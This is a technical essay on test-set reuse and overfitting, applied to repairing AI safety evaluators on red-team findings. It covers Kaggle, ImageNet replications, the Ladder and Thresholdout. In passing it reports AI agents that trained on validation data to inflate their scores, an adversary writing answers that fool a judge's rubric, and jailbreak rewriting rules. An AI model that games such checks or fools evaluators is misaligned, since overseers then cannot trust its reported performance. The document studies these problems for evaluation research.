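Researchers had reused the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images for about a decade, but no one had kept a private set for comparison. So for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedures as closely as they could to build new test sets, with 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. Classifiers were less accurate on the new images than on the originals, by 11 to 14 percentage points for ImageNet and 3 to 15 for CIFAR-10.

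The pattern across models does not suggest overfitting, although the size of the fall in accuracy does. Researchers had developed the newer models after more years of reuse, so overfitting should have inflated those models' scores most. Yet the rankings barely changed, and the better models lost slightly less accuracy than the others. Each extra point on the old test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set.

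Recht and colleagues think the new images were simply harder. For ImageNet, paid workers selected the candidate images that showed a given object. When the researchers chose new images that workers had selected about as often as the old ones, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the old images. When they used only the images that workers selected most often, it was 2.1 points higher. Both sets of new images came from the same website and had correct labels, so a small change in how people choose test cases can move accuracy by about 14 points.

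*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the matching was flawed because the measured shares were noisy. Some images had a high share partly because the few workers who saw them happened to select them, so these images looked easier than they were. Taking their shares at face value is the same error as trusting the score of the luckiest judge prompt. After measuring the shares again and correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues could explain all but 3.6 (±1.5) points of the 11.7-point fall.

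Some of those 3.6 points could still come from overfitting. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reuse might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the rankings unchanged. Kaggle's random divisions could have revealed such a uniform inflation, but the average gap there was close to zero.

### Tuning on the test set on purpose

The textbook rule is that researchers should not choose hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) by their effect on the test score. Researchers often break this rule, partly because organisers withhold the labels of official test sets, so people both tune and report results on the validation set. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measures the effect of breaking the rule deliberately.

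They used five benchmarks and eight models for each. In every run, they split the data at random, trained a model with 30 random configurations of its settings, and picked two winners, one by validation score and one by test score. They did 30 runs for each model on each benchmark, training 36,000 models in total. The inflation is the difference between the two winners' test scores. Because the validation and test sets were the same size and came from the same draw, this difference is also, on average, how much the test-tuned winner's test score exceeds its true accuracy.

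| Benchmark | Test cases per run | Average inflation across the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 509 | 1.3–2.8 points |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 736 | 0.7–1.6 points |
| MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same) | 750 | 1.0–1.6 points |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 1,763 | 0.2–0.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 11,040 | 0.1–0.2 points |

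Tuning on the test set inflated the average score in all 40 combinations of model and benchmark. In 35 of them, the inflation was smaller than the variation between runs. If the 30 configurations had been equally good and had made independent errors, picking the one with the highest test score would have inflated the score by about 4 points on RTE and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The measured inflation was lower, presumably because some configurations were better than others and models that learn from the same data make similar mistakes.

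The rankings hardly changed when Fregonara and colleagues tuned every model on the test set. Two neighbouring models swapped places on MRPC and two on CoLA, but the top model stayed the same. Tuning inflated all the models' scores by similar amounts, so it mostly didn't affect comparisons between them. However, when only one model was tuned on the test set, it overtook competitors in 18 of the 40 cases. A stable ranking also doesn't help someone who needs to know a model's actual accuracy.

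This experiment involves a weak form of reuse. The researchers drew the configurations at random, without using earlier scores, so only the final choice depended on the test set. Fregonara and colleagues warn that gaps could be larger for methods that learn from earlier results. They also trained models directly on the test cases, which raised accuracy to nearly 100 percent, while choosing among 30 configurations achieved less than a tenth of that gain.

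### Developers respond to clear improvements

These results are better than the worst case partly because the test sets are large. Another reason may be the one Blum and Hardt proposed, that developers react mainly to clear new records.

Suppose developers score 20 versions of a model and five of them set records. The first version sets a record by default, so the other four records can fall among the remaining 19 versions in 3,876 ways. The exact scores of 20 versions on 400 cases can form more than 10⁵² sequences. A developer who notices only the records can therefore follow far fewer paths when revising the model, and small lucky gains are less likely to influence the next version.

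*Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) describes a competition entry whose developers did act on small gains, tuning it on a public set of only 103 ultrasound images. The scoring method let them measure the effect of each decision to five decimal places. Decisions that changed the score by more than about 0.01 tended to help on the private set as well, but those with smaller effects did not. A safeguard based on the same 103 images failed to prevent this. The 0.01 threshold applies only to this entry and score, but Blum and Hardt's explanation would predict the pattern.

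Allouah and Duchi showed that ignoring everything but records gives less protection when a model can be best in several ways. In one of their examples, the first model has error rates of 10 and 90 percent on two criteria, the second has 40 and 40, and the third has 90 and 10. If the leaderboard averages the two criteria, the third model sets no record, because its average error of 50 percent is worse than the second model's 40 percent. But it does set a record for anyone who cares only about the second criterion.

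### Models make similar errors

When someone picks the best of several models, luck raises the winner's score less if the models make similar mistakes, and the same is true of prompts for the same judge. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) measured how similar the mistakes of 66 ImageNet models were in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of images. With the same accuracies but independent errors, the figure would have been 62 percent.

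This corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.6 between the models' errors. With that correlation, the top scorer among many equally good models would gain about two-fifths less from luck than if the errors were independent. Mania and colleagues also found high similarity among models from automatic searches on CIFAR-10, so the effect is not limited to models that researchers chose to publish.

Their theoretical guarantee improves much less. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the ordinary union bound covers 257,397 models chosen in advance, with every measured accuracy within 1 point of the truth. Taking similarity into account raises that number about fourfold. Because the allowed error depends on the logarithm of the number of models, this is equivalent to reducing the error by only a few percent. A stronger assumption about how the models' errors overlap improves the guarantee by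 several orders of magnitude, but it may not hold for every group of models.

Mania and colleagues expect that several explanations contribute at once. Recht and colleagues also found that their data did not clearly favour any one explanation, although the CIFAR-10 models shared many errors.

### Successful strategies are short to describe

Developers may run hundreds of experiments before they find a good model, yet a colleague could perhaps rebuild it from one line of instructions. If so, the model cannot depend on many details of the validation cases. Bertran, Roth and Wu tested this idea with AI agents in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. Agents suit this test because a new agent has no information about an earlier agent's experiments except what its prompt contains.

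The first agent, called the explorer, repeatedly rewrote a training program and saw each model's validation score. A second agent read the record of this search and condensed the strategy into a message of at most 32 tokens. A third agent received the message and the training data, but no validation data, code or record of the search, and tried to build an equally good model. One longer message, of 64 tokens, named a language model to fine-tune and listed the learning rate, the batch size and a few other settings.

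The eight datasets covered census records, synthetic gene data, film reviews, two kinds of image classification, image generation, language modelling and human preferences between chatbot answers. Bertran, Roth and Wu checked 41 points at which an explorer had set a new record. At 38 of them, with 32-token messages, the rebuilt model's validation score was within 5 percent of the explorer's, or better. The other three were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. On the language-modelling task, a strategy still worked when the message was cut to 16 tokens but failed at 8.

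The 5 percent margin makes this test easy to pass on some datasets. On the census data, agents with an empty message reached 79.2 percent accuracy, and explorers in a related set of runs reached 81.9 percent. That difference is within the margin, so an empty message would probably have passed too. The film reviews have the same problem, with 91.1 percent for an empty message and 94.3 percent for the explorers. The gene data are more informative. The figures there were 61.8 and 74.9 percent, so most of the improvement must have come from the message.

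In other runs, the explorer was told only whether each new model beat the previous best. It did as well as an explorer with exact scores, or slightly better, on fresh cases from all eight datasets. The agents therefore seem to have gained little from seeing small differences in score. This also supports Blum and Hardt's explanation, at least for AI agents.

The results make it plausible that simple strategies limit overfitting, but they don't prove that simplicity is the main reason. Even for a 32-token message, the description-length bound allows an error of about 20 points on 5,000 cases. In the one-bit runs on classification tasks, the measured gaps between validation and fresh cases were at most 1.9 points.

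Bertran, Roth and Wu then encouraged overfitting to test whether rebuilding a model could expose it. They told explorers to maximise the validation score by any means and let them open the validation data. For some tasks they also made the validation set much smaller (200 images for CIFAR-10) or added wrong labels. The explorers trained on the validation cases, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation score was more than 10 percent better than the score on fresh cases.

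New agents then tried to rebuild these models from messages of up to 128 tokens, without the validation data. The researchers counted a rebuild as a failure if the explorer's validation score was more than 5 percent better. All 38 inflated checkpoints failed, a sensitivity of 100 percent, and 58 of the other 64 passed, a specificity of 91 percent.

This is good evidence that the method can catch an agent that trains on its validation cases. The rebuilding agents had no access to those cases, so they could not have copied the trick even if the message had fully described it. The method is much less likely to catch ordinary overfitting from repeated selection. In the experiments by Fregonara and colleagues, selection inflated average accuracy by less than 3 points, which would usually fall within the 5 percent margin.

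## Whether the Kaggle evidence applies to safety evaluators

The evidence from competitions supports the argument that a few rounds of tuning a safety evaluator on red team findings should do little harm. Machine learning researchers have reused test sets thousands of times, on problems from loan defaults to photographs, and reuse has usually inflated their scores by no more than a point or two. Evaluator developers also try a version, look at its score and keep it if it is better, but they may do this ten times, while Kaggle entrants made thousands of submissions. Roelofs and colleagues even question whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes results more reliable at all, and suggest that distribution shift may be the more pressing problem.

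An experiment in AI safety had a similar result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents train small language models to reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception and giving in to jailbreaks. For each kind, the agents tested a series of training methods on three to five benchmarks. In all ten cases, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never optimised for.

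This argument is only as good as the resemblance between the two kinds of development, which is weaker than it looks.

### Scores and transcripts

Kaggle entrants, like the agents in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, see only a score on the hidden cases, but developers who repair an evaluator read the transcripts it missed. The Kaggle equivalent of those transcripts is the labelled training data. Entrants may study that data as closely as they like, and nobody treats a model's accuracy on it as an estimate of its accuracy on new cases. The Kaggle study compares public scores with private ones, both on hidden cases, so it contains no evidence about scores on cases that people have read.

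The Kaggle evidence therefore applies best to a laboratory that hides a validation set and tells its developers only the miss rate. It hardly applies to a miss rate measured on a development set, whose items developers can read. The hearsay experiment suggests how much reading the items matters, since GPT-5 gained 17 correct answers when it could read the test items and 3 when it could not.

### Hundreds of cases instead of thousands

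Roelofs and colleagues suggested a minimum of 10,000 test cases, but test sets for safety evaluators are often far smaller. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which builds an evaluator for signs of psychological risk in chatbot conversations, has human labels for 644 responses. It uses 70 percent of them to set thresholds, which leaves about 190 for the final test.

Chance errors shrink with the square root of the number of cases, so a lucky gain of 1 point on 10,000 cases corresponds to about 5 points on 400. Testing fewer versions of an evaluator only partly compensates. Suppose every version has a true miss rate of 15 percent and their errors are independent. The best of 1,000 versions, tested on 10,000 harmful transcripts, will look about 1.2 points better than it is, while the best of ten, tested on 400, will look about 2.7 points better. A small test set can therefore make an evaluator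 look a few points better than it is even if nobody reads the transcripts, though not by the 13 points in the invented example.

A small test set can also make a classifier look worse than it is. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a study of how to repair and monitor safety classifiers, used 300 labelled items to refit a classifier, another 300 to decide whether it was good enough, and 2,820 for a final evaluation. One version failed the 300-item check but passed the final evaluation.

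### Sets made only of failures

Kaggle usually divides its test cases at random, but a red team finding is included in a test set because the current evaluator got it wrong. A test set made only of findings therefore overstates that evaluator's miss rate and can make almost any fix look impressive.

In the invented example, version 1 missed 80 of the 400 transcripts and the final version missed 8. Suppose version 1 also missed all 8. Suppose too that version 1 would have missed 80 of the 400 fresh transcripts, and that the final version's 60 misses on them were 50 of those 80 plus 10 that version 1 would have caught.

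| Transcripts (invented) | Missed by version 1 | Missed by the final version |
|---|---|---|
| The 80 findings used for tuning | 80 (100%) | 8 (10%) |
| All 400 used for tuning | 80 (20%) | 8 (2%) |
| The 80 fresh transcripts that version 1 misses | 80 (100%) | 50 (62.5%) |
| All 400 fresh transcripts | 80 (20%) | 60 (15%) |

On fresh failures of version 1, the repair seems to cut the miss rate by 37.5 points, although nobody tuned the evaluator on them. The true improvement is 5 points, because the repair corrected the evaluator's verdict on 30 of 400 transcripts but introduced errors on 10 others. A set made only of version 1's failures cannot include those 10, since version 1 judged them correctly. The estimate of the final version's miss rate can also be too low or too high, depending on which transcripts are used. It is 10 percent on the findings used for tuning, 62.5 percent on the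 fresh failures of version 1, and 15 percent over all fresh harmful transcripts.

Weighting the findings differently would not help. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) points out that if a fixed rule excludes some cases, no reweighting of the rest can recover them. The laboratory therefore has to keep the harmful transcripts that version 1 caught.

Some of the improvement on a set of findings would appear even if developers changed nothing, because an AI judge may judge the same transcript differently from one run to the next. Suppose version 1 always misses 50 of the 400 transcripts, misses another 60 half the time, and always catches the rest. On its first run it misses the 50 and about 30 of the 60, which makes 80 findings. Run again on those 80, the same version misses the 50 and about 15 of the other 30, so its miss rate on the findings falls from 100 to 81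 percent. On all 400 transcripts it still misses about 80, because it now also misses about 15 of the borderline cases that it caught the first time.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Cases selected for an extreme result got that result partly by luck, so a second measurement tends to be less extreme. Even an evaluator that always gives the same verdict on the same input can show a similar effect, because a neutral rewording of its prompt may flip borderline verdicts in both directions. Developers can estimate the effect by rerunning version 1 on the findings, both with its original prompt and with a neutral rewording.

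A similar selection affects a result in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), which describes a system in which an adversary writes bad answers that score well under a judge's rubric, and a repair step then rewrites the rubric. The system repaired the rubrics of 2,796 tasks on which the adversary had won. The honest answer scored higher than the adversary's on 0.1 percent of these tasks before repair and 33 percent afterwards. The first figure is close to zero because of how the tasks were selected. A second attack on the unrepaired rubrics would probably have failed sometimes too, so the repairs may account for only part of the increase.

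Test sets built from failures can also distort comparisons between models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) removed examples from language test sets that were easy for a particular model. Models that shared a pretrained base with the filtering model usually fell several places in the rankings. Similarly, a laboratory that compared its own evaluator with a competitor's on its own evaluator's failures would put its own at an unfair disadvantage. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) calls absolute scores on such sets "meaningless as measures of model capabilities".

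Testing on another system's failures can reduce the problem. When Anthropic tested cheaper safety classifiers, its held-out cases included prompts that external red-teamers had written to attack other classifiers. Those prompts were difficult, but they weren't selected because the new classifiers got them wrong. Anthropic still recommended red-teaming the new classifiers directly before trusting the results.

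### Rankings and levels

Much of the reassuring evidence concerns rankings. The ImageNet classifiers' accuracy fell by at least 11 points on new images, but their order barely changed, so the ranking is good enough for choosing a classifier. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, argues that selecting the best model is different from establishing how good it is, and that current methods concentrate on selection.

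*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) gives a small example of the difference. It trained language models to assess their own answers, using one judge model for the training signal, then had two other judges score the results. The three methods kept the same order on every benchmark, but their absolute scores shifted.

A laboratory needs to know an evaluator's absolute miss rate to decide whether it is safe to rely on. In the invented example, the reused transcripts correctly show that the final version is better than version 1, but its miss rate on them is 2 percent when the true rate is 15. When miss rates are low, even an error that would be trivial in a Kaggle competition can matter. Few users will notice if a model's accuracy is 79 percent instead of 80, but an evaluator with a miss rate of 3 percent instead of 2 passes 50 percent more harm than the laboratory expects.

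### Many kinds of harm

A Kaggle leaderboard ranks entrants by a single score, while a safety evaluator may have a separate miss rate for each kind of harm. Allouah and Duchi showed in September 2026 that reacting only when a score clearly beats the previous best gives less protection against overfitting when there are several scores.

When submissions are judged by a single score, few can beat the previous best by a clear margin. If each new record must lower the error rate by at least 5 percentage points, there can be at most 20 records after the first submission, however many submissions people make. The test-set size needed to report the best score accurately therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of submissions.

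If users can weight several criteria freely, the number of possible records grows exponentially with the number of criteria. Each record can reveal something about the hidden cases, so once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log k, where k is the number of submissions, the required test-set size grows like √k. For a million submissions, log k is about 14 and √k is 1,000. These are growth rates, not test-set sizes, but they show how quickly the protection can disappear.

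The result is milder if users look at only one criterion at a time. With 38 criteria, like the dimensions that Petri's judge rates, and the same 5-point margin, there can be at most 760 records after the first submission. The required size then grows like √k only if there are about as many criteria as submissions. A laboratory that checks 38 miss rates over ten rounds meets that condition, but √10 is only about 3, so the theorem is little cause for concern there. An automatic optimiser that tests thousands of prompts and can trade one kind of harm against another is closer to the worrying case.

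Allouah and Duchi's attacks on four language-model benchmarks also show how far the published scores can drift when the attacker sees per-task scores or only records in one overall score. In nine out of ten trials, the best published score was never further from the best score on held-out cases than the gap shown here:

| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused cases | Gap with per-task feedback | Gap with one score |
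|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.54 points | 7.22 points |
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.36 points | 3.86 points |
| Open LLM | 6 | 1,278 | 11.93 points | 3.48 points |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.62 points | 2.00 points |
| Average | | | 8.36 points | 4.14 points |

Some of the gap with one score comes from ordinary differences between the two samples rather than overfitting. This explains most of the 2-point gap on HELM Lite, where the random submissions almost never set a record. The extra 4.2 points under per-task feedback better measure how much information the additional scores leaked. In the single-score column, the gap shrinks steadily as the reused set grows. Red team sets are closest in size to LiveBench, which had the largest gap with one score even though its attacker made only 2,048 submissions, compared with 32,768 on the others.

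Withholding feedback on small improvements helped, but much more with one score than with several. In Allouah and Duchi's test on HELM Capabilities, the attacker received feedback only when a submission improved by more than half a point. Under that rule, the final submission ranked first on the reused cases but not on the held-out ones in 8 percent of trials when the attacker received one score, and in 67 percent when it received feedback on each task.

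Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the same problem. To find out, they suggest tracing which comparisons guide later models and checking whether the gains last on fresh cases.

Separate miss rates for each kind of harm can mislead developers even without an attack. If 400 harmful transcripts cover ten kinds of harm equally and the true miss rate is 15 percent for each, the highest measured rate will be about 24 percent by chance. Developers will naturally work on that kind of harm first. When they test it on new transcripts, its miss rate will probably fall back towards 15 percent even if the repair did nothing.

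### Whether a few failures can teach a general rule

A defender of reuse could reply that competent developers look for the fault behind a group of failures rather than memorising transcripts, and that a few examples may be enough to find it. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a production guardrail at the security company Sangfor that learns in roughly this way. When a new kind of jailbreak appears, staff collect at least 30 examples. A language model extracts general rewriting rules from them, such as how to put a request into classical Chinese, and applies these rules to other requests, both harmful and harmless, to produce about 4,000 training cases. After six rounds, the guardrail did better on six new threats than several guardrails that had not been updated, including much larger ones.

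*ARES* (2026) also reports a broad improvement. It repaired both a language model and the reward model that scores its answers during training. The failure rate in red-teaming fell from 63.5 percent before the repair to 4.3 percent afterwards. Because both models changed, these figures don't show how much better the reward model became at recognising harm.

Other repairs were narrower. In *Recursive Reward Improvement*, the adversary attacked each repaired rubric again and found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases. *P2Patch* (2026) found a similar weakness in software repair. In 41 percent of its runs, a patch blocked the attack that had revealed a flaw but later failed against another attack on the same flaw. In both studies, attackers were looking for a way around the repair, which is a harsher test than new cases from the old source.

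Developers may also see a general fault where there is none. If they consider enough possible explanations for a set of failures, one will fit well by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes a check for this. It starts with a fixed list of properties, such as whether an input is long, and compares the error rates of cases with and without each property. It then shuffles the property labels to see how large a difference arises by chance, and accepts a pattern only if it also appears in held-out cases.

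Another reply is that strong language models already contain a good deal of knowledge about harm and need only short instructions, which leave little room for memorising transcripts. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* supports the premise, since 160 training prompts were enough to bring out a model's ability to assess its own answers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) reports that four rounds of rewriting the rubric for a judge of code quality brought no improvement, but telling the judge to give its reasons before its score raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 42.6 to 51.9 percent. Such a general instruction contains no details of any case, so it cannot overfit much.

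The reply is convincing for edits of that kind, but weaker for an evaluator that gets a new rule after every failure, because even a short rule can apply to only one transcript. Developers also cannot tell whether a rule is general or narrow by rerunning the cases that prompted it, since either kind of rule will fix those cases.

### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured the overfitting gap of a safety evaluator over a real repair loop. The nearest measurement is also from Wahi, whose code-quality judge exactly matched the reference score for 80 percent of the 15 software directories used to tune it, but for only 51.9 percent of the full set of 54. The full set includes the 15, so the judge must have matched about 16 of the other 39, or 41 percent. A difference this large would occur by chance only about once in a hundred times. But senior engineers scored the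 15 directories, while a language model scored the other 39, so part of the gap could come from the change in labels.

Wahi also reports a more encouraging result. After an optimiser revised the prompt of a contract-editing agent, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. Wahi considers this the strongest evidence of generalisation in the report, but the held-out gain amounts to only two cases.

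Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, study a judge that is closer to a safety evaluator. It rates chatbot conversations for bias, toxicity and inappropriate personalisation. They fed it streams of 500 conversation turns and updated its prompt up to six times, always measuring its error on turns it had not yet been tuned on. The gains on these new turns were substantial, but they shrank when the mix of human ratings changed abruptly. In one type of stream, nine of the twelve combinations of judge model and tuning method still had a lower median error than the original prompt immediately after the change. The error of the worst-affected combination went from 58 percent below the original prompt's to 12 percent above it, and was 25 percent below it by the end. Kleinkop and colleagues consider this consistent with specialisation to earlier feedback but do not claim to have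 shown overfitting. Their results show that tuning improved the judge, but not how much a score on reused cases would have exaggerated the improvement.

An experiment using existing methods could settle the question. Before anyone edits the evaluator, a red team would collect a large set of transcripts, and people would label all of them, including those the evaluator judged correctly. The researchers would then divide the transcripts at random by attack idea, so that variations on one idea stay together, and seal half of them. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a study of whether clearer rubrics help AI judges agree with people, took similar precautions. It kept all the items from one article or conversation on the same side of the split and extracted the human labels for the evaluation side only after sealing the final record of the experiment.

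Developers would repair the evaluator on the open half as usual and save every version. At the end, the researchers would run all the versions several times on both halves. Version 1 should miss about the same share of each half, and any difference would show how uneven the split was. A gap that widens with later versions would be overfitting. The experiment would need about 700 independent harmful transcripts in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 10 and 15 percent. It would need more if many transcripts came from the same idea.

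Adding a second team that saw only scores on the open half would show how much of the gap comes from reading transcripts. Several laboratories would have to repeat the experiment, because one repair loop is one observation. If the gap stayed within a point or two even for developers who read the transcripts, the reassuring argument would hold for evaluators too. If it stayed small only for the team that saw just the scores, the Kaggle evidence would apply to hidden validation sets but not to findings that developers have read.

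## Methods for reusing a held-out set

Until somebody runs that experiment, a laboratory cannot know how large the overfitting gap of its own repair loop is, but it can control what its developers learn about a validation set. Computer scientists have designed several algorithms that answer developers' queries about the hidden cases without showing them the cases. If developers learn about the cases only through such an algorithm, the error rates it reports come with an accuracy guarantee, however the developers use its answers.

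The guarantee comes from limiting the information in each answer, which reduces the number of possible versions of the evaluator that the union bound must cover. Suppose developers ask 50 yes-or-no questions about 400 hidden transcripts. The answers can form about 10¹⁵ sequences. At 95 percent confidence, the measured miss rate of the version they write after the last answer could then be off by up to 21.9 percentage points. If at most three answers can be "yes", the number of sequences falls to 20,876 and the allowed error to 13.1 points. The allowed error is 6.8 points for a version written without any answers. An answer that is nearly always the same adds little to the allowed error, and every method below relies on this.

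### Thresholdout

Thresholdout, which Dwork and colleagues published in 2015, uses the development set as a first guess about the hidden one. It works as follows:

1. The laboratory chooses a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, an amount of random noise and a budget.
2. Developers submit a version of the evaluator, and the algorithm computes its miss rate on both sets.
3. If the two rates differ by less than the threshold, which the algorithm has shifted by a random amount, it returns the development rate.
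4. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden rate with some noise added, and takes one unit from the budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Suppose the invented laboratory had 400 hidden transcripts as well as its 400 development ones. If an early version of the evaluator missed 17 percent of the development transcripts and 18 percent of the hidden ones, the method would return 17 percent, and developers would learn only that the figure they already had was about right. If the final version missed 2 percent of the development transcripts and 15 percent of the hidden ones, the method would return a figure near 15 percent, and this would use up one of the limited number of such answers developers can get.

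The noise makes the algorithm differentially private, so its answers hardly depend on any single case. Replacing one of 400 hidden transcripts changes a miss rate by at most 0.25 points, and the noise has to be much larger than that. Formally, an algorithm is ε-differentially private if, for any two sets S and S′ that differ in one case and any group of possible outputs O,

P(output from S is in O) ≤ e^ε × P(output from S′ is in O)

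When ε is small, the two probabilities are nearly equal. This property survives anything developers do afterwards. If they saw only private answers, then the next version they write is itself the output of a private algorithm, even though nobody can describe how they thought of it. Dwork and colleagues proved that for an evaluator produced in this way,

P(|hidden rate − true rate| > ε) ≤ 6 exp(−ε²n)

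Thresholdout's guarantee is only a little weaker than Hoeffding's bound for an evaluator fixed in advance. The number of hidden cases it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of versions tested, so it can check very many versions as long as few of them overfit the development set.

Dwork and colleagues tested the reuse of a held-out set on synthetic data. They drew 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be expected to be right more than half the time on new data. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and a magnitude of at least one standard error in each, then built a simple classifier from up to 500 of them. With 500 attributes, the classifier's accuracy was over 63 percent on both sets.

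The whole figure is due to chance. An attribute that passes the check will, by chance, have a correlation of about 0.015 with the hidden labels. That is far too small to matter alone, but the sum of 500 such attributes would be right on about 63 percent of the hidden cases. Small advantages add up in the same way in the attack with coin-flip classifiers, but this analyst was following a common and well-meant procedure.

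When the analyst could consult the hidden set only through Thresholdout, with a threshold of 4 points, the classifier no longer overfitted that set. The reported accuracy could still be off by up to 4 points, because Thresholdout returns the training accuracy whenever it is that close to the hidden-set accuracy. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes weakly predicted the label, and a classifier using only those 20 would be about 61 percent accurate. The analyst still found a good classifier, so Thresholdout had not hidden the real signal.

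These experiments used less noise than the proof requires, and Dwork and colleagues say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use. Those values are impractical for red team transcripts. To test 50 versions with a budget of five and be 95 percent confident that every answer is within 5 points of the truth, a laboratory would need about 25 million hidden cases. With 400 hidden cases and a budget of only one, holding the generalisation error in the formula above to 11 points would require noise with a standard deviation of about 26 points in each comparison.

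Thresholdout also suits a repair loop poorly because each round of overfitting uses up some of its budget, and developers who read the misses and write rules for them may overfit in almost every round. Two changes that Dwork and colleagues describe would help. A one-sided version uses the budget only when the hidden miss rate is higher than the development rate, which is the error a safety team fears. The proof also holds for any first guess used in place of the development rate, so a laboratory whose development rates are usually 10 points too low could add 10 points before submitting them.

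A companion algorithm, SparseValidate, accepts any yes-or-no question about the hidden set and stops after a fixed number of "yes" answers. It adds no noise, and Dwork and colleagues prove its guarantee by counting the possible sequences of answers, as in the 50-question example. The later methods for selecting evaluators mostly build on this simpler idea.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt noticed that running a competition leaderboard is easier than the problem Thresholdout solves, because a leaderboard has to report the best score so far accurately but doesn't have to score every submission. Their algorithm, the Ladder, publishes a new error rate only when a submission's rate on the hidden cases is lower than the published best by more than a step size the organiser chooses. Otherwise it repeats the old rate. Published rates are rounded to a multiple of the step.

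Suppose five versions of an evaluator have hidden miss rates of 20, 18.5, 14, 13 and 8 percent, and the step is 5 points. The Ladder publishes 20, 20, 15, 15 and 10. Developers never learn that the second version scored slightly better than the first, so they cannot base further changes on a difference that may be luck.

With a step of η, there can be only about 1/η improvements. To describe everything that developers have learned, it is enough to list when those improvements came and what the Ladder published each time. Blum and Hardt count these lists and obtain, after t submissions,

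P(published best is off by more than ε + η) ≤ exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) ln(4t/η) + 1)

A small step η makes the published score more precise but allows more improvements, so the best setting balances the two. At that setting, the error shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of hidden cases. No leaderboard can do better than the square root, and Blum and Hardt left open whether a better method could reach that rate. For 50 submissions at 95 percent confidence, the error bound is about 18 points with 5,000 hidden cases and 44 points with 400.

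The Ladder did much better than this in tests. Blum and Hardt attacked it with random submissions scored on 4,000 hidden labels, adapting the attack to combine only the submissions that had set a record. The final score was no further from the true score than the luckiest of the same number of random submissions would be. The attack fails because random records quickly become rare. Among 1,000 equally good submissions, only seven or eight are expected to beat all earlier ones, so the attacker has very little to combine.

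They also replayed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The Ladder's rankings were nearly the same as Kaggle's. A few neighbouring places in the top ten changed, but the differences were not statistically significant. This shows that withholding small improvements does little harm to a real leaderboard, but not that it prevents overfitting, because the entrants had hardly overfitted.

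For these tests, Blum and Hardt used a version that sets its own step. It publishes a score when a submission improves on the old best by more than one standard error of the difference between them. If the new evaluator and the old best disagree on 40 of 400 harmful transcripts, the new one needs to be right on at least 24 of the 40. This is lenient, since an evaluator that was no better would pass about 13 percent of the time. Blum and Hardt call this significance test mainly heuristic, because it does not account for the number of tests or for how later submissions depend on earlier answers.

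### One bit per version

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* limits the feedback from each test to a single bit. Before the search starts, the laboratory sets how many versions it will test, such as 50, and how many improvements it will allow, such as 7. After each test, developers learn only whether the new version had a lower error rate on the hidden cases than the best version so far. The search ends when it reaches either limit.

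The first version always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to beat. The history behind the jth improvement is therefore just a choice of which later tests brought the other j − 1, and there are at most N = C(49, j − 1) such choices, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If the seven improvements share a 5 percent chance of error equally, the allowed error at each is

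ε = √(ln(2N × 7 / 0.05) / 2n)

| Improvement | Possible histories | Allowed error, 5,000 hidden cases | Allowed error, 400 hidden cases | Upper limit if the evaluator misses 3% of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 points | 8.4 points | 6.8% |
| 3rd | 1,176 | 3.6 points | 12.6 points | 9.4% |
| 5th | 211,876 | 4.2 points | 15.0 points | 11.0% |
| 7th | about 14 million | 4.7 points | 16.6 points | 12.3% |

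The errors are small enough for many purposes with 5,000 cases, but with 400 they are far too large for measuring a miss rate of a few percent. The last column uses another formula from *What Fits*, which is sharper because rates near zero vary less by chance than rates near 50 percent. Even with this formula, an evaluator that misses 3 percent of 400 hidden transcripts at the seventh improvement could have a true miss rate four times as high.

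In the experiments with AI agents, the five classification tasks had hidden sets of 5,000 to 50,000 cases, and the sharper intervals extended 0.6 to 2.5 points from the measured rate. In some runs, the intervals for early and late models did not overlap, which shows real progress at the stated confidence.

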